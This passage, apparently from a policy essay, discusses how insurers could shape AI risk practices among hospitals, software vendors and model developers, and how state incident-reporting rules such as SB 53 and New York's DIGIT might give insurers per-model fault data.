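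Without a mandate, insurers will probably influence hospitals and software vendors more than developers, because these customers need cover and insurers can test the systems they use. Insurers might put some indirect pressure on a developer if several refused to cover software built on its model until the developer answered questions about known faults. Hundreds of vendors would then ask the developer for the same answers. But any insurer that asked fewer questions could take the business, so the pressure might not last.

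Schwarcz and Wolff thought that mandatory reports, such as those under SB 53, could help insurers by building data on risks and safeguards. Insurers would need to see that data, but so far the states plan to publish only combined incident figures, which won't show an insurer whether its 240 customers share a dangerous model. A count of reported faults for each released model, sorted by type, would be much more useful, and New York's DIGIT could consider requiring one under its power to add publication rules.
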